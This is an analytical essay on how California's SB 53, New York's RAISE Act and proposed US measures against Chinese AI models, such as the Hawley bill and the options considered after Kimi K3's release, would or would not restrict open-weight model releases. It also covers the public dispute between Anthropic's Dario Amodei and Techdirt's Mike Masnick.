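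Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The developer must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

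A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it guards its unreleased weights. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using its models internally.

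Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The clause on fines applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

The signed RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same two thresholds and nearly the same duties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. Large frontier developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

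### What the two laws ask of an open developer

Neither law mentions open-weight models or exempts them. SB 53 mentions the open-source community once, in a list of groups a state department must listen to when it reviews the law's definitions each year. Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing its weights.

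An open developer above both thresholds could perform nearly all of the duties before release. The security duty covers only unreleased weights, so it ends when the weights are published. Neither law contains a shutdown duty, and CSIS finds none in the newer Illinois and Michigan bills. The developer largely decides what to promise in its framework, but it can be fined for breaking those promises. Copying a closed company's commitment to suspend abusive customers would therefore be a mistake, because an open developer can't cut off people who have downloaded the weights.

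Incident reporting is more awkward, because a developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models and neither law specifies whether a copy modified by a stranger still counts as the developer's. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The rewritten statute omits this provision. The omission probably matters little, because the reporting deadline runs only from when the developer learns of an incident. The law doesn't require the developer to search for incidents, and it can amend its report later.

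People who fine-tune an open model are also fairly safe from being covered, because both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that only fine-tunes doesn't meet that definition, even though the rule for counting compute, read alone, might add the original training run to its fine-tuning and make the result a new frontier model.

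New York's registration clause is less clearly drafted. It forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, but sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who does so. A hosting company might worry that it could owe the penalty for running an open model whose developer never registered. The better reading is that only those who must file can be punished for not filing, since the penalty applies for each day an entity fails to file "as required by this section". Registration is also not a licence, because the clause gives the regulator no express power to reject a filing.

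As written, neither law bans open weights, either literally or de facto. In effect, they may currently bind only closed developers, but this is hard to establish because developers don't have to publish their training compute. From 2027, New York will publish a list of registered large frontier developers, but the law doesn't require the list to identify which of their models crossed the compute threshold.

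Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that the compute threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, so no current model meets it. The two claims can't both be right, because a company without a frontier model is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The second claim is doubtful, since publicly known models had already reached half the threshold by April 2024.

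Meta and OpenAI are on that list, and both have published weights. When a company qualifies because of a closed model, its smaller open models are still not covered, because the framework and the transparency reports concern only frontier models.

### RAISE before and after the rewrite

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed in June 2025, based its threshold on developers' spending on computing rather than their revenue. It also had a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

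| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | A developer that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue |
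| Duties of other frontier developers | None | Transparency and incident reports, no false statements |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not forbidden, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
| Incidents to report | Include malicious or unauthorised use that shows an increased risk | Mostly those that cause injury or a catastrophe |
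| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite widened the bill's reach on one point. The June version did not cover a training run above 10^26 operations if it cost less than $100 million. On the earlier hypothetical chip, which sustains 10^15 operations a second, such a run takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $100 million only if a chip rents for at least $3.60 an hour. The signed law counts the run whatever it costs, so it will draw more developers into the lower tier as computing gets cheaper.

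### The AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 10 June 2025, two days before the vote, on behalf of what it called the open source AI community. In announcing the letter, it warned of a de facto ban, saying the bill's effects would include "effectively blocking the release of frontier open source models in the state". According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the group also predicted that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York at all.

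After the vote, the AI Alliance ran a campaign page asking for changes or a veto. The page wrongly claimed that the law bound developers who spent more than $5 million in compute on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. The $5 million threshold determined whether a distilled model counted as a frontier model, but only a "large developer" had duties, and a large developer must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have had no duties, because it would have needed about 17 such projects to pass $100 million.

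The mistake was easy to make, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary also lists the $5 million among the tests for a large developer. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill put that figure in the definition of a large developer, next to the $100 million, and counted a distilled model regardless of its cost.

The distillation clause did apply to companies that had already spent the $100 million. If Meta had trained a covered model and then published three smaller models distilled from it at a cost of $10 million each, all three would have needed a safety protocol, recorded tests and safeguards. That is a real burden for an open developer, because most people only have the hardware to run small models.

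The campaign page went further and claimed that an open developer would have to assess and mitigate "all potential risks" of any model distilled from its own, which it called an impossibility. Under the June text, the pre-deployment duties fell on the large developer of the model being deployed, and an outsider who distilled a model would normally be responsible for it. The original developer did have to describe how it tested whether its model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, but it could do that before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, so the test didn't have to cover all potential risks.

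The complaint about 72-hour reports was also overstated. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. Nothing in the text required the developer to monitor downstream use, the duty that the page described and that an open developer can't fulfill. But it was fair to object that "unauthorized use" is a strange idea for weights that anyone may download.

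The prohibition on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" gave critics much better grounds for calling the RAISE Act a ban on open source. Like SB 1047, the June version of the act banned open release of some models while allowing closed release of the same ones, because filters and account checks could reduce a closed model's risk to a reasonable level. Developers had to judge for themselves which risks were unreasonable.

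The drafters had softened this a little by counting harm done by another person against the developer only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A lawyer could still argue that keeping the weights private was a safety protocol that would have prevented the harm. The act provided for no damages, so a developer faced at most a $10 million penalty and a court order for a first violation.

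A second trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked Hochul to veto the bill, saying it would remove the legal protections developers use to manage liability for what others do. This appears to refer to a clause in the earlier print that voided contract terms shifting liability to users. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

The signed law dropped the distillation clause and its $5 million threshold, the prohibition on deployment, and the "unreasonable risk" standard. It also stopped treating unauthorised use by itself as a reportable incident and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Almost everything the campaign said about open models in particular concerned provisions that were removed. The 72-hour reporting deadline stayed, but it covers a narrower set of incidents.

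The campaign page's one surviving complaint was that the act would burden well-resourced American companies while leaving out foreign developers. That complaint was never really about openness. Both versions of the act apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, wherever the developer is based, and weights that anyone can download are available in New York. The page was right that the law left out small foreign developers, but the law also left out small American ones.

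There is little evidence yet that the signed laws have had a chilling effect. New York's is not in force. In California, Meta was reportedly planning in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, nearly a year after Newsom signed SB 53. That counts slightly against the prediction that such laws make companies keep their models closed, though it is only a reported plan.

### When an open model would reach 10^26

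How soon an open developer reaches the threshold depends on how much compute it uses for training. A common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, which in many recent designs are a fraction of the total. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

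A hypothetical open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would use an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold. If the developer used five times as much compute each year, it would cross the threshold after about 16 months. If it only doubled its compute each year, that would take three years. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which the statutes count. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the total, the model would have used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and at fivefold growth the developer would cross about two months sooner.

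The same formula suggests why an open model can fall outside the law even when the company that made it is covered. Even if all of gpt-oss-120b's roughly 120 billion parameters were used for every token, OpenAI would have needed to train it on about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, seven times as many as in the example.

The full duties also depend on revenue. Suppose the hypothetical developer earns $80 million in 2026 and releases its model in January 2027, and its revenue triples each year while its compute grows fivefold. It becomes a frontier developer around May 2028 and owes transparency and incident reports. It earns $720 million in 2028, so the full duties begin in January 2029. If it gives its models away and its revenue stays at $80 million, the full duties never begin, however large its models become. If a big advertising company owns it, the parent's revenue counts, and the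 full duties begin in May 2028 with the first covered training run.

The estimates given earlier put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. If open developers used as much compute as closed ones to reach each level of capability, they would also cross any compute threshold six to twelve months later. But they often use much less, so this kind of projection may not fit real open models well.

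Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its open-weight model released in July 2024. If training compute grew fivefold a year, its successors would have crossed 10^26 in about seven months. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which DeepSeek says has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet V3 did better than the Llama model on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. Starting from V3, the same growth would take a little over two years to reach 10^26.

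Both models are old for this field, so these figures can't show who is above the threshold in late 2026. They do suggest that no single forecast will fit all open models. A rich company that publishes weights and keeps scaling up will probably cross a fixed threshold eventually. A developer that competes by using less compute may stay under it for years, and even after crossing it would face the full duties only if it also earned more than $500 million.

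### Capable models below the line

The problem for supporters of these laws is that developers who economise on compute could keep open models close behind closed ones in capability without ever reaching the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take 5 × 10^25 in 2027, so an open developer one year behind could match the earlier frontier without training what the laws define as a frontier model.

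*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example from around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved through reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before answering, rather than through a huge increase in training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

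Models of this kind also do better when they use more computing power to work out an answer. Whoever downloads an open model decides how much to use, and neither law counts it. The June version of RAISE would have required developers to test what happened if somebody ran the model with more computing power. The signed law leaves the tests to the developer's framework.

Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that fails and has to restart. SB 53 and RAISE include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but don't specify whether to count these other uses, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^25 operations could not be sure whether it had crossed the threshold. States might also count differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept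 them below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also a growing number of models that nobody considers dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even a fixed threshold has this second problem. As ordinary developers grow past it, regulators with few technical staff have more companies to watch and less time for the riskiest ones.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

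They propose a law that would apply to any company spending more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so the group is easy to identify. A company could not escape the law by training several models just under a compute limit. The regulator would look at how the company as a whole manages risk, including matters unrelated to any particular model, such as how it protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems.

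SB 53 and the signed version of the RAISE Act use tests for both the company and its models. The revenue test applies to the company, but the company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Whether such a law measures revenue or spending matters a great deal to open developers, because they earn little from their weights but still pay to train them. The hypothetical developer with $80 million in revenue could spend $400 million of its investors' money on training. It would be exempt under a $500 million revenue threshold but covered under a $300 million spending threshold. Open-source advocates should therefore prefer a revenue test, which both states chose.

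Under either test, students, universities and small companies can publish what they like. Regulating companies works worst when these small developers publish their models' weights. A small company with a dangerous closed model can serve only as many users as its computers can handle, and the authorities can make it stop. If it publishes the weights, large cloud firms can run the model for millions of people the next day, so the developer's size no longer limits the harm.

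The laws are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. A large Chinese developer such as Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, easily exceeds the revenue threshold. But a $1 million fine would be hard to collect from a developer with no American business, and it would not recall weights that had already been released.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial answer. They see frontier regulation's main task for now as helping the government and the public understand the risks before those risks become obvious. The biggest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so watching them should give some warning before a small open developer gets there. That works as long as small developers stay behind. To act on the warning, a state would need a further rule covering the small developer, or the sites and cloud firms that distribute its model.

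In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". People who fear that the rules will later be extended to open models can quote this finding, which is better evidence than a guess about the sponsor's motives.

Widening SB 53 takes a new vote, though. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A state department now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

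New York's regulator has more discretion. It can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but the act gives it no express power to move either threshold. The first proposed expansion is a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, which would have outside verifiers check whether large frontier developers follow their own frameworks. The bill would make the law more expensive for companies it already covers but would not extend it to new ones.

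## Proposals that would restrict open models: the dispute over Chinese weights

The California and New York bills at most barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Some federal proposals came closer than any others in American politics to a literal ban on open weights, because they would have kept Americans from obtaining or using open models made in China, regardless of what the models could do.

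### Senator Hawley's import clause

On 29 January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to cut almost all ties between American and Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had launched R1 only days earlier (Inside Global Tech, 2025). R1 was an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model. In a press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Hawley spoke of "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

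Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill does not mention weights, downloads or open source, so its effect on a person who downloads DeepSeek's model depends on what "technology" and "importation" mean.

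The bill's definition of technology includes any software, tool or service developed to make AI function, which a court would probably read to include a file of weights. The bill doesn't define importation, so a defence lawyer could argue that the word covers only physical goods crossing a border. But the list of covered technology includes cloud-computing services, which reach the United States only as data, so the drafters can't have been thinking only of physical shipments. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write regulations, and could have settled the question either way.

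The penalties come from existing export-control law. Under the U.S. Code, an individual who wilfully breaks that law faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* takes its headline from these penalties. The article describes the offender as someone who "knowingly" downloads a Chinese model, which is slightly too broad because "wilfully" in a criminal statute usually means that the person knew the act was unlawful. Someone who downloaded the model without having heard of the law would more likely have faced the civil penalty, which does not require wilfulness.

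A separate part of the bill sets fines of up to $100 million for organisations that do research with Chinese institutions, but these fines do not cover imports. The bill also forbids Americans to transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly from a Chinese company, so anyone who downloaded a technical report along with the weights might have faced a second legal risk.

The critics' reading was therefore reasonable. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the penalties could be ruinous for "AI researchers and users alike". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a civil liberties group, worried about the bill's effect on open development outside the large technology companies, according to Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek*.

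Under the definitions used here, the import clause is a literal ban on downloading, but it targeted Chinese AI in general. It would have applied to closed Chinese chatbots as well as DeepSeek's weights, but not to American open models. It also had a large gap, since it covered importing a model but not owning or running one. A company that downloaded R1 before the deadline could apparently have kept using it and given copies to other Americans. Someone who later downloaded the same file from a server in the United States could have argued that nothing had crossed a border.

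The bill's export clause received less attention but could have done more damage to open source. It would have prohibited the export of AI technology to China, with no exception for material already public. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that if an American researcher posted code and a Chinese institution downloaded it, the law would treat that as an export. The same reasoning applies to weights. A large company could perhaps check who downloads its model, but a university laboratory could not, and neither could stop the first lawful recipient from posting another copy. On this reading, the clause would have been a de facto ban on open releases by Americans.

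Gupta and Reddie also thought the bill too broad to enforce. One part of its definition of AI covers any software that uses computation to make decisions or collect data, which is nearly all software. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations, so American companies would have to work out whether they were importing it. Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to fail unless Congress changed it heavily. It had no co-sponsors when Hawley introduced it, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2025) lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

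### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

The Trump administration also discussed measures against Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, officials considered four:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
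- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI companies.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

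Officials blocked all four because they wanted to keep regulation from interfering with innovation. Some of those officials had left by the summer of 2026, when a new model renewed interest in the idea.

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the best American models, and that Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Many American companies were already using cheap Chinese models, so one nearly as good as the leading closed models threatened the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public.

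David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, responded on X on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". On 20 July, Axios reported the four abandoned options and said momentum for a ban was growing again. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions against foreign companies that steal from American ones. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to make K3.

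The industry reacted within days. A group of start-ups published a letter on 22 July. A much bigger one, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. It compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the coalition, with Meta and Palantir among the other signatories. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote the letter.

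The letter makes the familiar points about control of data and independence from suppliers, and also argues that open weights increase competition. It disputes the assumption that closed models are safer, arguing that outsiders can't detect some of the ways closed models fail and that if everyone relies on a few providers, one failure affects everyone.

Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but added their names within days, after people remarked on their absence. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon. Anthropic did not sign. Willison considered the signatories' fear of a ban reasonable because the Commerce Department had recently restricted two closed models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, in an unpublished letter, to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to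 Fable returned only on 1 July. The episode shows how quickly the government can act against a model it considers dangerous, and how much easier this is when the model is closed, since Anthropic could switch off access.

The US may never have been close to a blanket ban on Chinese open models. The New York Times reported in late July that officials preferred action against particular models on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Phoenix Tech's Chinese account of the same reporting (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that officials were still weighing their options and leaned towards treating Chinese open models as a separate security question. In August, the Times reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had debated stronger intervention. The Decoder's *Silicon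 Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists the options in that report as sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

### Enforcing a ban on a file that anyone can copy

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, and from then on no American order could have removed every copy. But a government can still make a model much harder to use, especially one as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (GZERO Media, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an inexpensive disk. Running it, though, requires enough fast memory to hold all of it, or about ten data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent it from a company that has the chips.

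Those companies are few and easy to find. They have offices, bank accounts and government contracts, and most would obey an order to take a model down. A ban on business use would also work fairly well against ordinary companies, even if officials could not see which models they ran. Auditors, investors and large customers ask about legal compliance, and an employee might report a violation. Smaller models are harder to control because one person can run them on a laptop.

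The reported options would have worked in different ways, and only some of them deserve the word "ban".

| Option | What it would require | Could an American company still run a copy it already had? | Nearest sense of "ban" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import prohibition, as in Hawley's bill | Nobody may bring Chinese AI technology into the country | Apparently yes | Literal ban on downloads from China |
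| Ban on a named model | Nobody may host or use it, if the order covers both | No | Literal ban on that model |
| Entity List | Americans need a licence to supply the developer | Yes | Chilling effect |
| Bar on cloud companies dealing with the developer | Cloud companies end their contracts with it | Yes | Literal ban only if the rule also covers hosting the weights |
| Hosting only with guaranteed security and liability | The host vouches for the model and pays for any breach | Yes, if the rule covers only companies that serve others | De facto ban on hosting |
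| Official warning | Nothing | Yes | Chilling effect |
| Procurement rules | Government agencies avoid the model | Yes, except for government work | Literal ban on government use |

Axios reports that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That may be true in practice, because cautious legal departments might forbid downloads, but the list restricts what Americans send to a company. It doesn't obviously forbid them to download a file the company has already given away. The bar on cloud companies raises a similar problem, since a cloud company that downloads K3 and runs it without a contract with Moonshot is arguably not doing business with Moonshot.

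The hosting order could have had a stronger effect than it seems. A company could legally host a Chinese model only by guaranteeing that it was secure, and no host could honestly do that, because nobody can yet prove that a large model contains no hidden behaviour. The result is the same as with any de facto ban, although here the impossible duty falls on the host instead of the developer.

Any of these rules would also have had to address models derived from Chinese ones. According to National Law Review, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen. A company could avoid a rule that ignored derivatives by fine-tuning Qwen slightly and renaming it. But a rule that included them would cover thousands of models made by Americans, and some users of these models don't know their origin. Gupta and Reddie point out that the government has struggled to trace the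 origins of ordinary software even though it has required lists of components since 2021.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the more basic objection that a ban on business use would most likely be obeyed by legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This is a good argument against using such a ban to prevent misuse. But some officials also feared that a Chinese model might contain a backdoor that could harm the company using it. The argument is weaker against a ban meant to address that risk, because the businesses likely to obey it are the ones it is meant to protect.

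### What came of the options by December 2026

By early December 2026, no American ban on publishing, downloading, hosting or using Chinese weights seems to have taken effect. The Decoder reports that the administration retreated after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American open models more competitive. Industry officials also expected no harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's September visit. The White House testing framework published in August did not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) observed that this left the question of Chinese models unresolved.

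On 19 November the Commerce Department instead restricted access to computing power, issuing a rule on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Under the rule, foreign organisations also risk being placed on the Entity List for helping to evade the chip controls, but not for publishing models.

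This may still mean fewer or later open models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had missed its expected November release. One source thought the new rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases might come more than a year apart, up from about six months, if it lost all access to foreign computing power. These are predictions from unnamed people, and GLM-5.5 was already late for reasons the report doesn't fully explain. Chinese developers can also train on Huawei chips, though there are not yet enough of them.

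Such a rule isn't a ban on open weights in any of the four senses. It applies to closed Chinese models as much as open ones, and requires nothing of anyone who publishes or downloads weights. If it works, American users will have fewer good open models, but the ones that exist will remain legal.

The proposal most likely to restrict the publication of Chinese weights came from Beijing. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them concern AI, and that the technical thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The ministry said the controls would not cover access through an API,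 website or app.

If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, a Chinese developer above the thresholds will need permission to release a model openly but not to sell access to it. The rules would then burden only open releases, the reverse of the American rules that affect only closed models. A refused licence would be a literal ban on releasing that model abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. While they consider it, developers already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

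### Amodei's denial

On 27 July Amodei responded to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban. He wrote in a statement on the company's website that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

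His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst case might be a secret model that only the Chinese army has. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, because developers give up control of the models they release.

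He then proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He also proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Small developers and universities would be exempt if their models were less capable. He wrote that the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, rather than a decision made beforehand.

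Amodei also disagreed with the industry letter about safety. The signatories think more problems get found and fixed when more people can examine a model. He thinks it is at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. Neither side offers much evidence about AI models in particular.

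The July statement doesn't specify what would happen to a model that failed the tests, but Amodei had been clearer in June. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* quotes him as saying that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if the models do not meet high safety standards. A government can block the release of an open model but can't reverse it.

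Amodei's denial is accurate in the sense that he opposes a ban on open models as a category. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, also reads his proposals as narrower restrictions. But if a regulator can block a model's release, the rule is a literal ban on the models that fail its test. The rule's wording would apply equally to closed models, but, as with SB 1047, they might pass more easily if the test counted their filters. Amodei does not specify whether it should. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he again said the right rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

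### Masnick's reply

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, replied two days after Amodei's statement. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), he writes that Amodei opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible.

Techdirt (2026) objects most to the measures against distillation. It argues that a safety test finds dangerous abilities no matter how a model acquired them, so also punishing distillation hurts cheaper competitors without improving safety. It compares distillation to learning from someone else's work, and notes that Anthropic trained its own models on pirated books. It is less critical of testing, which it calls important. It accepts that testing would cover Anthropic's own model, Claude, but warns that a legal requirement could turn into paperwork that only big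 companies can afford.

Masnick's argument about distillation works against Amodei's second fear but not his first. Officials can use an American safety test to learn whether a public model helps people make weapons, but the test can't slow down a model that the Chinese government trains in secret. Amodei wants to restrict distillation mainly to slow down such models. Someone could doubt that distillation makes much difference to Chinese military power, but Masnick doesn't argue that.

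None of Amodei's three measures bans open weights as such. The chip controls do not restrict what anyone may publish. Action against distillation would forbid one training method, and developers could comply by using another. Moonshot says it already does, and VOA reports that the company attributes K3's improvement to a new architecture rather than distillation. Anthropic disagrees and in September named Moonshot among the companies whose distillation efforts it had disrupted. If the government punished distillation by forbidding Americans to use the resulting weights, that would be a literal ban on those models. Amodei did not ask for this in his statement, but Bessent's talk of sanctions suggested something like it.

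Mandatory testing comes closest to a ban, for the reasons given above, although Masnick spends less time on it. Developers can do the tests before release, so the requirement is not a de facto ban on open models in general. His warning about cost is a prediction of a chilling effect. How strong that effect would be depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests. The exemption for less capable models addresses part of this concern, but a start-up that publishes a frontier model would still have to pay.

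Masnick's headline still holds only as a claim about supply. If Chinese companies lose access to both American chips and American models' answers, their open models will probably be worse or arrive later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation mostly affect the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the major releases. So Masnick is right that Amodei's programme would be bad for people who rely on Chinese open models. But calling the programme a ban makes the disagreement harder to follow, because Amodei can truthfully deny that it is one.

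### The reports of private lobbying

Many people did not believe Amodei's denial because they had read reports of lobbying. The New York Times reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had been approaching officials in Washington about Chinese open models. The Decoder summarises this as lobbying to restrict the models. Phoenix Tech gives a milder version, citing five people who said the two companies lobbied regulators and expressed concern. It says separately that allies of OpenAI were quietly pushing for restrictions. In August the Times reported that both companies had cited national security in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. An unnamed source told Axios that the leading laboratories "or their allies" came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

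OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic declined to comment on the August report. None of the accounts includes a document written by either company, such as a memo or a draft order, so readers must rely on the newspapers' judgement of their sources. The reports could be true without Amodei having lied, because a company can ask for action against Chinese competitors and still oppose a ban on open weights everywhere, and his public statement does roughly that.

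Some of the suspicion came from public remarks. The policy writer Dean Ball had joined OpenAI in July as head of strategic futures. According to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, he wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service, and that he expected the administration to try to reduce their use. He later said he was not recommending this, and OpenAI said he was not speaking for the company.

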